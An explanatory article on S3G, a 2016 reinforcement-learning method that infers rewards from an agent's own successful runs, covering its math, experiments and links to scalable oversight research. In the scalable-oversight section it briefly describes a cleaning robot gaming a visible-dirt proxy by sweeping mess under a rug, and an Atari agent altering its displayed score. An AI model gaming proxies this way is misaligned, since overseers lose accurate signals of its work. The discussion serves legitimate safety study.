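# Semi-Supervised Skill Generalization (S3G): Training Simulated Robots Where Rewards Are Missing

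## What problem was S3G meant to solve?

Semi-supervised skill generalization (S3G) is a machine learning algorithm for training robots by trial and error when their designers can measure success in some places but not others. Finn, Yu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and tried it on four simulated control tasks. They published the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017.

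S3G is a reinforcement learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* acts, receives a score for how well it is doing, and adjusts its behavior to raise that score. For example, a robot arm might have to put a cup on a shelf. In the laboratory, cameras track the cup, so a computer can continuously calculate its distance from where it should be. The *reward function* is the rule that turns this distance into a score, called the reward. The arm's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action (here, the force at each joint) from what it observes. An *episode* is one attempt, which runs from the starting position until time runs out. Training runs many episodes and changes the policy to increase the total reward per episode. Researchers formally describe one such setting as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of the possible states of the arm and cup,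 the available actions, the dynamics (how each action changes the state) and the reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Now the arm is used in people's homes, where shelves hang at different heights, cups are heavier, and there are no tracking cameras. The arm can still move and record what it observes, but it no longer receives a reward signal. Finn and colleagues point out that the reward often depends on facts outside the agent, such as the position of every object in the room or, for a dialog system, whether the user is happy.

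The task has not changed. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* with a human supervisor who gives the rewards. Once the supervisor leaves, the agent observes no rewards, but the supervisor would still give the same ones if present. So there is a right way to behave in the unmeasured home, but the arm has no direct evidence of what it is.

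Judging whether a robot has done its job remains hard ten years later. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods that replace rewards hand-made for each task with reusable evaluators built on large pretrained models. They tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots and found none that signals when the camera has missed the view needed to judge success.

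### Many settings, one reward

Because homes differ, Finn and colleagues assume a probability distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$ over settings. For the arm, this would give the chance of meeting each kind of kitchen. Each setting is an MDP $\mathcal{M}_i = (S, A, T, R)$, with states $S$, actions $A$, dynamics $T$ and reward $R$. The agent generally does not know $T$. The reward function $R$ is the same in every setting, so a cup on the shelf counts as success in every kitchen.

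Two sets of settings come from this distribution, the *labeled* set $L$ and the *unlabeled* set $U$. The agent may act and gather experience in both, but it can read its reward only in $L$. The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mathcal{M}}\big[R(s_0, a_0) + R(s_1, a_1) + \dots + R(s_H, a_H)\big]\Big]$$

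Here $s_0$ and $a_0$ are the state and action at the first step, $s_1$ and $a_1$ those at the next, and so on up to the horizon $H$, the last step of an episode. The sum is the total reward of one episode, with every step weighted equally. The inner expectation averages that total over any randomness in the policy and the dynamics, and the outer one averages the result over the settings in $p(\mathcal{M})$. $L$ and $U$ restrict what the agent can find out during training, but they don't appear in the formula, which covers every setting, whether or not rewards are measured there. Finn and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has rewards on closed courses but none on highways and city streets. Its designers want it to cope with all the roads it might meet.

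The names come from semi-supervised learning, where a program learns to classify data such as photographs from a few examples that people have labeled and many that they have not. The analogy is loose, because a label gives the correct answer, while a reward only scores the action the agent took and doesn't show whether another would have been better. The shortage is also different, because Finn and colleagues let the agent collect episodes with rewards in $L$ without limit. But they stipulate that no amount of practice in $L$ alone is enough for good performance across the whole distribution; otherwise, the agent would not need $U$.

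S3G depends on the assumption that $R$ is the same everywhere, which ensures that the arm's lab experience is relevant in the kitchen. But the arm still does not know the value of $R$ in situations that never came up in the lab. Kazemipour and colleagues state that if there is even one reward the agent can never observe, no algorithm can guarantee the best policy, because the agent cannot distinguish between two worlds that differ only in that reward. S3G faces this problem whenever $U$ contains states that $L$ lacks, so any solution has to extrapolate.

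The definition doesn't make fully clear how far S3G must extrapolate. It treats $L$ and $U$ as samples from one distribution, and Finn and colleagues say they are not concerned with large, systematic differences between the two. But their own examples don't fit this well, because closed courses aren't a random sample of roads, and in the experiments some unlabeled settings have taller walls or heavier arms than any labeled one. They rely on those experiments to show how much variation the method can handle.

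Two established practices are related to this problem but don't solve it. The standard one is to train a policy in $L$ and use it unchanged elsewhere, hoping that it carries over. This *labeled-only policy* learns nothing from its experience in the homes, even if it fails there repeatedly. Researchers had also seldom checked how well such policies carry over. Popular benchmarks of the time, such as the Arcade Learning Environment of Atari games, used the same conditions for training and testing.

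Transfer learning combines what an agent learned in one domain with experience from a new one, so that the agent learns faster or better there. But it normally requires rewards in the new domain too, so the arm would still need tracking cameras in every kitchen. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent has to improve from kitchen experience that has no rewards. S3G attempts this by inferring a reward from the agent's earlier successes in the lab.

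### A cleaning robot that nobody has time to inspect

The idea was already part of AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by Amodei, Olah and colleagues in June 2016, set out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior caused by poor design. One of the five is *scalable oversight*, where the designers know the correct objective, or at least have a way to evaluate it, but lack the resources to evaluate it often.

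Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want to maximize something like how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking over the result in detail. No user will do that for every training episode, so the designers use signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is any visible dirt on the floor. These signals are slightly wrong. For example, a robot that sweeps a mess under the rug does well on visible dirt. The robot should also throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. It could check by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot do that all day.

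Amodei and colleagues frame this problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, or of the steps within them. Its performance is still measured by all the rewards, so it must also do well when it can't see them. In the *random* version, the episodes with visible rewards are chosen at random. In the *active* version, which they find most interesting, the agent requests to see the reward where that would help it most, and it should keep both its requests and its total training time low. In a footnote, they credit much of the discussion to an informal essay by one of them.

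*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a 2016 workshop) formalized the active version. At each step the agent chooses an action and whether to see the reward at a fixed query cost $c > 0$. It tries to maximize total reward, seen and unseen, minus its total query costs. Even simple cases require some planning. If the agent only has to choose repeatedly among several options with unknown average payoffs, the best plan is to ask for a while and then never again, because once it stops asking it learns nothing new, and the time left to use an answer only gets shorter. Seeing a reward is useless if it cannot change what the agent does. For example, every game of chess passes through the opening position, so knowing the reward there could not change any move.

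The proposal uses easily obtained signals as *proxies*, quantities that predict the true reward under certain conditions. Amodei and colleagues consider finding proxies and learning when each one holds an important part of the task. The cleaning robot might discover that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" closely matches the detailed evaluation, and later that checking for visible dirt takes less effort and matches it nearly as well. It could then learn a good policy from very few detailed evaluations.

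They also suggest a benefit for safety. If the robot hid the mess under the rug, the user's reaction would no longer track the true reward, so a robot that relies on that reaction for easily obtained feedback would have a reason not to hide it. This is a conjecture, and it depends on the rare detailed inspections being reliable. If the inspectors never lift the rug, the robot can't learn that hiding the mess is worse than cleaning it up.

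Amodei and colleagues first propose a deliberately easy test. An agent learns a basic control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, but receives the reward on only a random 10% of episodes. The goal is to learn nearly as quickly as it would with a reward in every episode. For comparison, they suggest an agent that learns only from the rewarded episodes, which they expect to be very slow. The unrewarded episodes are still useful because they show how the cart and the pole move.

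The next test would be Atari games, which the agent should be able to learn from a handful of true reward signals because the score on the screen is an almost perfect proxy for the true reward. A harder variant lets the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one. After that would come a task with a much more complicated reward, perhaps controlling a walking robot or an industrial process, with a human giving the rewards directly.

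### How the two formulations differ

Finn and colleagues cite Amodei and colleagues for discussing semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a research direction, but the two papers use the term for rather different problems. Amodei and colleagues wrote first and cite only Finn's earlier work on guided cost learning, a method for inferring a reward from demonstrations.

For the cleaning robot, chance or the agent's own request decides which episodes have a reward. In S3G, every lab episode has one and no home episode does. This affects how much a program can learn from the scored episodes about the rest. If chance picks a tenth of all episodes, they are a fair sample of the rest, so a program that learns to predict rewards from them will eventually be trained on every common kind of office. An agent that can request rewards may do better still, because it can ask for them where it is most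 unsure. The arm's scores all come from the lab, and it can't request more in the kitchen because nobody is there to give them.

The two robots also face different shortages. The cleaning robot has too few evaluations. If the user had unlimited hours to inspect offices, every episode would get its true reward and the robot could be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The arm's designers can evaluate it as often as they like, but another million evaluations in the same lab would not solve their problem, because they lack variety in the places where they can measure.

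Success therefore means something different in each case. Amodei and colleagues ask how quickly an agent learns, and one that ignores unscored episodes should still reach a good policy given enough time. Finn and colleagues ask whether an agent can succeed in the harder settings at all. Their labeled-only policy may never work there, and the unlabeled experience is meant to help the agent do better. A method could pass one test and fail the other. An agent that learns to balance a pole from a tenth of the rewards may still drop a pole heavier than any it trained on, and an agent that can balance the heavier pole may have needed a reward on every training episode.

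Later work puts both problems into one framework. A *monitored MDP* adds to the ordinary MDP a second process, the monitor, which determines when the agent sees its reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use it to study a simulated plant-watering robot whose owners are not always at home. In one version, the robot can ask for monitoring at any step for a penalty of 0.2 reward points, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues had in mind. In another, it cannot ask, and the monitor works only in the left half of the room, so the two halves correspond to $L$ and $U$ on a small scale. Kazemipour and colleagues make the same distinction between their framework and active reinforcement learning, where the agent can always see the reward by accepting a penalty. In a monitored MDP, the agent may have to go somewhere with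 instruments to see the reward, and some rewards may stay hidden wherever it goes.

The rewards also differ. The cleaning robot's true reward is a human judgment that takes hours to form, while the arm's is a distance that a computer could calculate at once if it had the right sensors. *AI Alignment*, a survey that first appeared in 2023, traces scalable oversight to two difficulties. One is the 2016 concern about the cost of having people evaluate AI systems frequently, and the other is that some behavior is so complex that people struggle to evaluate it at all.

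The emphasis has since moved toward that second difficulty. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives both this definition and the older one, which concerns making good use of limited human oversight. S3G addresses only the older problem, because its agent lacks a measurement that anyone with the right equipment could make, and people would have no difficulty judging the result.

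## How does S3G learn where it sees no reward?

S3G treats the arm's own lab runs as examples of good behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning* because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behavior. The examples, called *demonstrations*, are usually recordings of a human expert. In S3G, they come from the agent itself, once it has learned the task in the labeled settings.

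Finn and colleagues give the algorithm as a short loop:

1. Train a policy $\pi_{RL}$ in $L$ by reinforcement learning on the measured reward. This is the labeled-only policy.
2. Run $\pi_{RL}$ in $L$ and store the runs as demonstrations.
3. Start a pool of comparison runs, which at first contains only the demonstrations.
4. Run a second policy, $\pi_\theta$, in $U$ and add its runs to the pool.
5. Update a neural network $\tilde{R}_\phi$, the reward network, so that the demonstrations become more probable under its rewards.
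6. Update $\pi_\theta$ to earn more of the reward that $\tilde{R}_\phi$ assigns.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6, then return $\pi_\theta$.

The symbols $\theta$ and $\phi$ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the policy and the reward network.

S3G uses the measured rewards directly only in step 1. After that, it keeps the *trajectories*, the sequence of states and actions in each run. Everything it learns about the task in $U$ therefore depends on how good these demonstrations are. If the arm still drops the cup in a tenth of its lab runs, those failed runs also serve as demonstrations, because the algorithm has no step that removes them.

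### Why the demonstrator should be a little random

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring a reward function from an expert's behavior, as ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could explain that behavior. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every behavior is optimal, including the expert's.

S3G narrows the choice with *maximum-entropy control*, in which an agent maximizes its reward plus its *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its behavior is:

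$$\pi_{RL} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\mathcal{M}\in L}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

The S3G paper has a minus sign before the entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, here and in its other objectives. That would penalize randomness, but according to the text, the objective encourages random actions when all options are about equally good, so the sign should be a plus. The error may come from *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, Finn, Levine and Abbeel. The minus sign is correct there because that method minimizes a cost minus the entropy.

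An agent that follows this objective perfectly produces each trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(R(\tau))$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory. $Z$, the *partition function*, is the sum of $\exp(R(\tau))$ over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the arm has two ways to shelve a cup, with total rewards of 2 and 1. It will choose the better one about 2.7 times as often. If every reward were ten times larger, the ratio would be about 22,000, which is close to ordinary reinforcement learning.

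The formula assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that when results are partly random, a trajectory's probability also depends on how likely those results were. An agent that planned by assuming its trajectory would turn out well would take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward, so methods for random dynamics need a correction.

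Randomness helps by making the demonstrations varied. If the arm always moved the cup along the same path, the data wouldn't show whether the path or the destination mattered. Finn and colleagues expect varied demonstrations to yield rewards that transfer better to $U$. They had already tested the entropy term in the guided cost learning paper, on a simulated point that moves to a fixed goal. Without the term, the learned paths were about right on average but had no variation.

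The exponential model also suits S3G better than human demonstrations. Step 1 trains the demonstrator on an objective whose optimal policy follows the model, whereas nobody knows whether a person's movements do. The match is still approximate because training never finds the optimal policy exactly.

### Updating the reward

Step 5 looks for rewards under which the model would probably have produced the demonstrations. For $N$ demonstrations $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$, the average log-probability is

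$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{R}_\phi(\tau_i) - \log Z_\phi$$

and the update increases it. (The S3G paper prints a sum in place of the average, but then it would have to subtract $\log Z_\phi$ once for each demonstration. The guided cost learning paper uses the average.) The first term favors high rewards for the demonstrations. The second prevents the network from simply giving everything a high reward, because that would increase $Z_\phi$ as well.

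Suppose only three trajectories are possible. In A the arm puts the cup in the middle of the shelf, in B it leaves the cup near the edge, and in C it drops the cup. The demonstrations are 80% A and 20% B. All three rewards start at 0, so the model gives each trajectory a probability of 1/3. Each trajectory's gradient, which is how fast $\mathcal{L}$ rises as that trajectory's reward rises, equals its share of the demonstrations minus its probability under the model. An update of step size 1 adds each gradient to the matching reward.

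| Trajectory | Share of demonstrations | Probability before | Gradient, and new reward | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.333 | +0.467 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.333 | −0.133 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0.22 |

B loses reward because the model gave it a probability of one third, but it appeared in only a fifth of the runs. With more updates, the probabilities of A and B approach 0.80 and 0.20, and A's reward settles about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) above B's. C's reward keeps falling. If the demonstrator follows the exponential model exactly, 1.39 is also the true difference in reward between A and B. The method can therefore recover this difference without using any scores, but it can't recover the absolute rewards, because adding the same number to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged.

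$Z$ is easy to calculate for three trajectories but impossible to calculate for a real arm. The controllers in the guided cost learning experiments ran for five seconds and chose 20 actions a second, so each run had 100 steps. If an arm with seven joints could use only ten different forces at each joint, it would have $10^{700}$ possible sequences of actions. The forces actually vary continuously, so the number of sequences is infinite. The agent also doesn't know the dynamics, so it can't calculate where a sequence would lead without trying it.

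S3G estimates $Z$ from the $M$ runs in its pool by *importance sampling*:

$$Z_\phi \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(\tilde{R}_\phi(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Here $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability that the policy used for run $j$ produces that trajectory. Dividing by $q$ corrects for how often the policy produces each trajectory. In the example, the exact value of $Z$ is 3 at the start. If a policy chooses A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, every A contributes $1/0.5 = 2$ and every B or C contributes $1/0.25 = 4$, so the average over many runs is 3. But a policy that splits its runs evenly between A and B, and never tries C, gives an estimate of 2. It also produces no runs of C, so the update has none whose reward it can lower.

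The pool includes the demonstrations as well as the runs from $U$. Finn and colleagues add the demonstrations because the estimate of $Z$ is very noisy early on, when the policy has made few runs. The guided cost learning paper gives another reason, which applies when each update uses only a small batch of runs. If the pool leaves out the demonstrations, the network can keep raising their rewards while the estimate of $Z$ barely changes. The objective can then grow without limit, and in practice it often did.

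### Updating the policy

In step 6 the policy has the same kind of objective as in step 1, but with the inferred reward and in the unlabeled settings:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,\mathcal{M}\in U}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\tilde{R}_\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)$$

The policy is S3G's final output, and it also supplies the runs for estimating $Z$. Importance sampling works best when $q(\tau)$ is proportional to $\exp(\tilde{R}_\phi(\tau))$, because every run then contributes the same amount and the estimate has no noise. A perfect maximum-entropy policy has this distribution. A better policy therefore gives a better estimate of $Z$, which makes the next reward update more accurate.

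Finn and colleagues update the policy with mirror descent guided policy search, which Montgomery and Levine (2016) designed in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* to train large networks from few runs. For each of several starting positions, the method fits a simple linear model of how the robot moves, using recent runs. It uses that model to improve a *local controller*, a basic policy that only has to work from that position, and limits how far the controller may depart from the current network. Supervised learning then trains a single network to copy all the local controllers, and the cycle repeats. Montgomery and Levine report that an earlier method of this family trained a camera-based policy with nearly 100,000 parameters in under 200 episodes. S3G could use other methods for this step, but less efficient ones would need more runs.

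### What S3G took from guided cost learning

Most of this method comes from guided cost learning, which infers a *cost* (a reward with the sign reversed) from human demonstrations. Earlier methods often had to solve the whole control problem again after every change to the cost. Guided cost learning alternates small updates to the cost and the policy, using each set of runs to update both.

One of its experiments shows why S3G keeps updating the reward in $U$. People guided a real robot's arm by hand through 30 demonstrations of pouring almonds into a cup, with the cup in a different place each time. In tests at two cup positions, the robot got 84.7% of the almonds into the cup when it learned the cost and the policy together at the test position, but only 34% when it kept a cost it had already learned and trained only a new policy. On an easier task, placing a plate in a rack, both approaches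 succeeded every time. Finn and colleagues suggest that runs in the new situation show what distinguishes success from failure there, which a few demonstrations cannot fully cover.

S3G replaces the human demonstrations with the agent's own runs from $L$, so nobody has to be able to perform the task. The inferred reward also has to generalize further than in the plate task, where the test position lay between positions that people had demonstrated. Some of S3G's unlabeled settings lie well outside the labeled range.

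### The simpler alternative: predict the reward

A more obvious approach is *reward regression*. A network learns to predict the measured rewards in $L$ from the agent's observations, typically by minimizing the squared prediction error. The agent then trains in $U$ on the predicted rewards. Unlike S3G, this method uses the measured rewards directly, but the network stops learning once training moves to $U$.

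Finn and colleagues expect reward regression to generalize better than the labeled-only policy because the reward is separate from the dynamics. For example, a heavier cup needs different forces but belongs on the same shelf. They also expect the reward predictions to become unreliable in $U$, where the arm reaches states it rarely or never reached in $L$. Training the policy can make this worse, since it steers the arm toward the states with the highest predicted reward, including those whose reward the network overestimates.

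*Bridging Dynamics Gaps via Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge for Cross-Domain Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the method. It fits a reward model by squared error in a domain with rewards, then applies the model in a domain without them. Because the same action can have a different result in the second domain, the model scores only the states before and after the action.

S3G can correct rewards that are too high. Suppose the reward network mistakenly gives a high reward for holding the cup over the sink. The policy learns to hold it there, and those runs enter the pool. No demonstration resembles them, so the next update lowers their reward, just as it lowered C's in the example.

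Finn and colleagues also argue that the alternating updates act as reward shaping or a curriculum, with the reward guiding the agent through easier stages first. They don't spell out the mechanism, but the update rule suggests one. At first the kitchen arm may not lift the cup. Lifting is then the clearest difference between its runs and the demonstrations, so the network assigns it a higher reward. Once the policy lifts the cup reliably, the remaining differences are finer, such as whether the cup stays upright. None of the paper's experiments isolates this effect.

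### Could the network learn to recognize the lab?

The same comparison could also teach the network to reward the wrong features. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that guided cost learning is equivalent to a form of generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations and another, the *discriminator*, learns to tell them from real examples. Here the policy is the imitator, and the learned reward is part of the discriminator. Training the reward therefore favors any feature that separates demonstrations from the policy's runs. In S3G, all the demonstrations come from $L$ and all the policy's runs come from $U$. If the lab has white walls and the kitchen has tiles, the discriminator can separate the two by the white walls at least as well as by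 a cup on the shelf.

The S3G paper does not discuss this problem, but a simplified calculation shows how it could arise. Suppose the reward is the sum of a bonus for white walls and a bonus for a shelved cup, both starting at zero. Half of the pool is successful lab demonstrations, half is failed kitchen runs, and every run counts equally. The gradient for each bonus is the feature's frequency in the demonstrations minus its frequency in the pool. This is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for both features, so the two bonuses grow equally fast, and the cup bonus still helps the kitchen arm. Now suppose that 80% of the kitchen runs succeed. The cup is then on the shelf in 90% of the pool, so its gradient is only 0.1, while the gradient for walls is still 0.5. As the arm improves, training therefore increases the wall bonus much faster than the cup bonus.

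A bonus for white walls would not mislead the arm directly. The arm can't change the walls, so every kitchen run misses the bonus equally and the best run still scores highest. But once the network can tell lab runs from kitchen runs by the walls, it has little left to learn from the cup. Features that the arm can influence, such as its speed, are more dangerous. If the arm moved quickly in the lab, the network might penalize a slow kitchen run that succeeds with a heavier cup.

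In the original derivation, $Z$ covers the trajectories that are possible under one environment's dynamics. S3G, however, takes demonstrations from $L$ and estimates $Z$ largely from runs in $U$. When the dynamics of $L$ and $U$ differ, as they do with a heavier arm, the likelihood formula no longer strictly applies.

Researchers have found this weakness in closely related methods. *Guided Cost Learning* warned that camera images often differ greatly between human demonstrations and the policy's own runs. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy to fool a discriminator. In *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) argued that GAIL will probably fail if the expert and the learner act in different environments, because the discriminator will quickly pick up on those differences. They instead trained the discriminator on features that reveal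 as little as possible about the environment. They also added failed runs from the expert's own environment, so that the discriminator could not identify success from the background alone. S3G could add failed runs with little extra work, since the arm fails many times in the lab while it is learning.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed this problem in simulated robot arms that learn from camera images. GAIL could learn to lift a block, but it failed when they placed two irrelevant blocks nearby. They write that, as in the calculation above, signs of success distinguish the agent from the expert less as the agent improves, so the discriminator relies more on irrelevant features. They add that Finn's maximum-entropy methods have similar drawbacks. Their method takes images from the start of each run, before the robot has done anything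 useful, and penalizes the discriminator if it can tell the expert's images from the agent's. It matched the human demonstrators on four tasks.

In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) instead penalized discriminators that rely on features whose link to expert behavior changes between settings. On a simulated four-legged robot, this raised the average true reward from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the demonstrators' 4,304, though results varied widely between runs.

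How serious the risk is depends on what S3G's reward network receives as input. In three of the four experiments, the observations leave out the property that differs between $L$ and $U$, such as the height of a wall or the mass of the arm, so the network could distinguish the two settings only through the robot's motion. In a real kitchen, camera images would include the tiles, which the network could use to tell the settings apart.

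## What did the experiments show?

Finn and colleagues tested S3G on four control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. It succeeded more often than the labeled-only policy on all four tasks, and more often than the *oracle*, a comparison policy with access to the true reward in every setting, on two. The oracle result is surprising because S3G had to infer a substitute for that reward.

### The four tasks

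Finn and colleagues tested S3G on four tasks of their own design, all in simulation. In each task, the agent chooses the forces or torques applied to the robot.

In the simplest task, a point-sized robot moves in two dimensions and has to get around an obstacle to reach a goal. The obstacle is 0.2 high in the labeled setting and 0.5 high in the unlabeled one. The robot observes its own position and velocity.

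In the second task, a two-link arm has to move its tip to a given point. It observes its joint angles, the position of its tip, and how fast these are changing. The arm's mass, for which the paper gives no unit, ranges from $7 \times 10^{-9}$ to 70 in the labeled settings and up to 7,000 in the unlabeled ones.

In the third task, the same arm has to reach targets in different places, which cover a wider area in the unlabeled settings. The policy and the reward network receive a color image of 64 by 80 pixels, taken at the start of the run, rather than the target's coordinates. In these three tasks, success means getting within 5 cm of the goal.

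The last robot is a "half-cheetah", a simplified running animal with six joints. It has to jump over a wall in a tenth of normal gravity, and it succeeds if it fully clears the wall. The wall is 0.2 meters high in the labeled setting and 0.5 meters in the unlabeled one. The robot observes 20 numbers that describe its pose and motion.

Neither the point robot nor the cheetah observes the height it has to clear, so each needs one way of moving that works for every height. A cheetah that always jumps high enough for the 0.5-meter wall will normally clear the lower one too, so generalizing on these two tasks mostly means learning to handle the hardest case. The arm is different because its velocities give some information about its mass, since a heavy arm speeds up slowly.

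### Success rates

Finn and colleagues tested each policy on a range of settings that covered both the labeled and the unlabeled ones. They report these success rates:

| Task | Labeled-only policy | Reward regression | S3G | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Arm, varying mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Arm with vision | 69% | below 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Half-cheetah | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

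S3G beat the labeled-only policy by 14 percentage points on the obstacle task and by 23 on each of the others. The tests included the labeled settings, where the labeled-only policy had trained, so S3G's lead in the unlabeled settings alone may be larger. For example, if half of the tests were in labeled settings and both policies always succeeded there, an overall lead of 23 points would mean a lead of 46 points in the unlabeled settings.

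Reward regression, which trains on predicted rewards, did surprisingly badly. The results show it outperforming the unchanged labeled-only policy on at most two of the four tasks, although Finn and colleagues write that it is often more effective. On the obstacle task, it lowered the success rate from the labeled-only policy's 65% to 29%, which shows that an agent that keeps practicing with a bad reward can end up worse than one that stops learning.

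These comparisons depend partly on how many runs each policy used, which the table below lists. Where it gives two numbers, the first is for labeled settings and the second for unlabeled settings. The oracle's runs came from the unlabeled settings, but with the true reward provided.

| Task | Labeled-only policy | Reward regression | S3G | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 250 | 250 + 300 | 250 + 300 | 250 |
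| Arm, varying mass | 200 | 200 + 900 | 200 + 900 | 300 |
| Arm with vision | 250 | 250 + 1,170 | 250 + 1,300 | 650 |
| Half-cheetah | 600 | 600 + 1,400 | 600 + 1,400 | 600 |

S3G and reward regression had the same amount of experience on three tasks and used the same reward network architecture, so theirs is the fairest comparison in the paper. S3G beat reward regression by 50 points on the obstacle task and 38 on the arm with varying mass, but by only 6 on the cheetah, which Finn and colleagues leave out when they list the tasks where S3G did better. However, S3G differs from reward regression in both how it learns its reward, which it infers from successful runs instead of measured scores, and when, since it keeps updating that reward in the unlabeled settings. Freezing S3G's reward network before training the new policy would show which difference matters more, but the paper doesn't include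 that test.

The comparison with the labeled-only policy is less even, because on the cheetah S3G used 2,000 runs in total and the labeled-only policy used 600. Finn and colleagues assume that extra practice in the labeled settings would not be enough. This is plausible for a wall that the robot never encounters in those settings, but they don't report results for a labeled-only policy with the extra runs, so the experiments don't test this assumption.

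### How could the true reward do worse?

On the obstacle task, the oracle succeeded 36% of the time, less than half as often as S3G. The labeled-only policy succeeded 65% of the time, even though its training never included the taller obstacle. The oracle should have easily matched both, since it had access to the reward everywhere and they did not.

Finn and colleagues attribute this to reward shaping. They cite Guo, Singh and Lewis (2013), who observed that the true reward is not always the best one to learn from when samples, computing power or network size is limited. The true reward correctly ranks the finished behaviors but may give little help in finding the best one.

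This could easily happen in the obstacle task. The paper doesn't state the task's reward, but suppose it is the negative of the distance to the goal, and the goal lies 0.3 behind a thin wall. A robot that heads straight for the goal gets stuck against the wall at a distance of 0.3. To get over a wall 0.2 high, it has to pass through a point 0.36 from the goal, so it loses very little reward. For a wall 0.5 high, that distance is 0.58. A robot partway up the tall wall therefore gets less reward than one stuck at the bottom, and an algorithm that improves its policy in small steps may never find the way over.

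S3G's demonstrations come from a robot that has already learned to get past the low wall, so the inferred reward can favor the whole route, including the climb. The result for reward regression also fits this explanation. A network that accurately predicts the true reward also copies its poor shape, and reward regression scored 29%, close to the oracle's 36%. It is still unclear why demonstrations of passing a wall 0.2 high would be enough to guide a robot over one more than twice as high.

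Besides shaping, the starting point of training could have made a difference. On the cheetah task, the oracle, S3G and reward regression all started from a copy of the labeled-only policy, so they could already jump a low wall. The oracle then did best, at 86%. The paper mentions no such head start on the obstacle task. If the oracle started from scratch on the tall wall there, it faced a harder learning problem than the labeled-only policy did. It would have been useful to also test an oracle trained on the low wall first. The paper is also not entirely consistent about how the oracle trained. In the discussion of results, it learns in both the labeled and unlabeled settings, but in the appendix, its samples come from the unlabeled ones.

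A simpler possible explanation for the oracle's 80% on the arm with varying mass is that its policy needed more practice. The oracle had 300 runs altogether, while S3G had 900 in the unlabeled settings on top of 200 in the labeled ones. This explanation is much weaker for the obstacle task, where S3G had 300 unlabeled runs and the oracle had 250, so the two surprising results may have different causes.

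The table lists only success rates, which *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends partly because they don't depend on how researchers shape the reward. But a policy trained to maximize reward isn't necessarily the one that succeeds most often, so the oracle could have earned more true reward than S3G and still had a lower success rate. For example, an arm that always stops 6 cm from its target has a much smaller average distance than one that stops 1 cm away half the time and 50 cm away the other half (6 cm against 25.5 cm). Yet under the 5 cm rule, the first arm never succeeds, while the second succeeds half the time.

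Later work on learned rewards produced a less surprising result. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) learned rewards for a simulated robot arm from a small number of human annotations and unlabeled recordings. Their agents trained on a fixed set of recorded runs, so learning a reward could not give them extra practice. The resulting policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The researchers also found that an imperfect reward model can still produce a useful policy. These results don't rule out better shaping in S3G, because the algorithms and tasks differ, but they are a reason not to expect inferred rewards to beat true ones in general.

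### Three random seeds

The results for the obstacle, the arm with varying mass and the cheetah are averages over three training runs, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). The paper doesn't give the number of runs for the arm with vision, and the table of success rates has no measure of spread. An average of 36% could come from three policies with similar success rates, or from one that succeeds 98% of the time and two that succeed 5% of the time, and these cases would call for quite different explanations of the oracle's failure.

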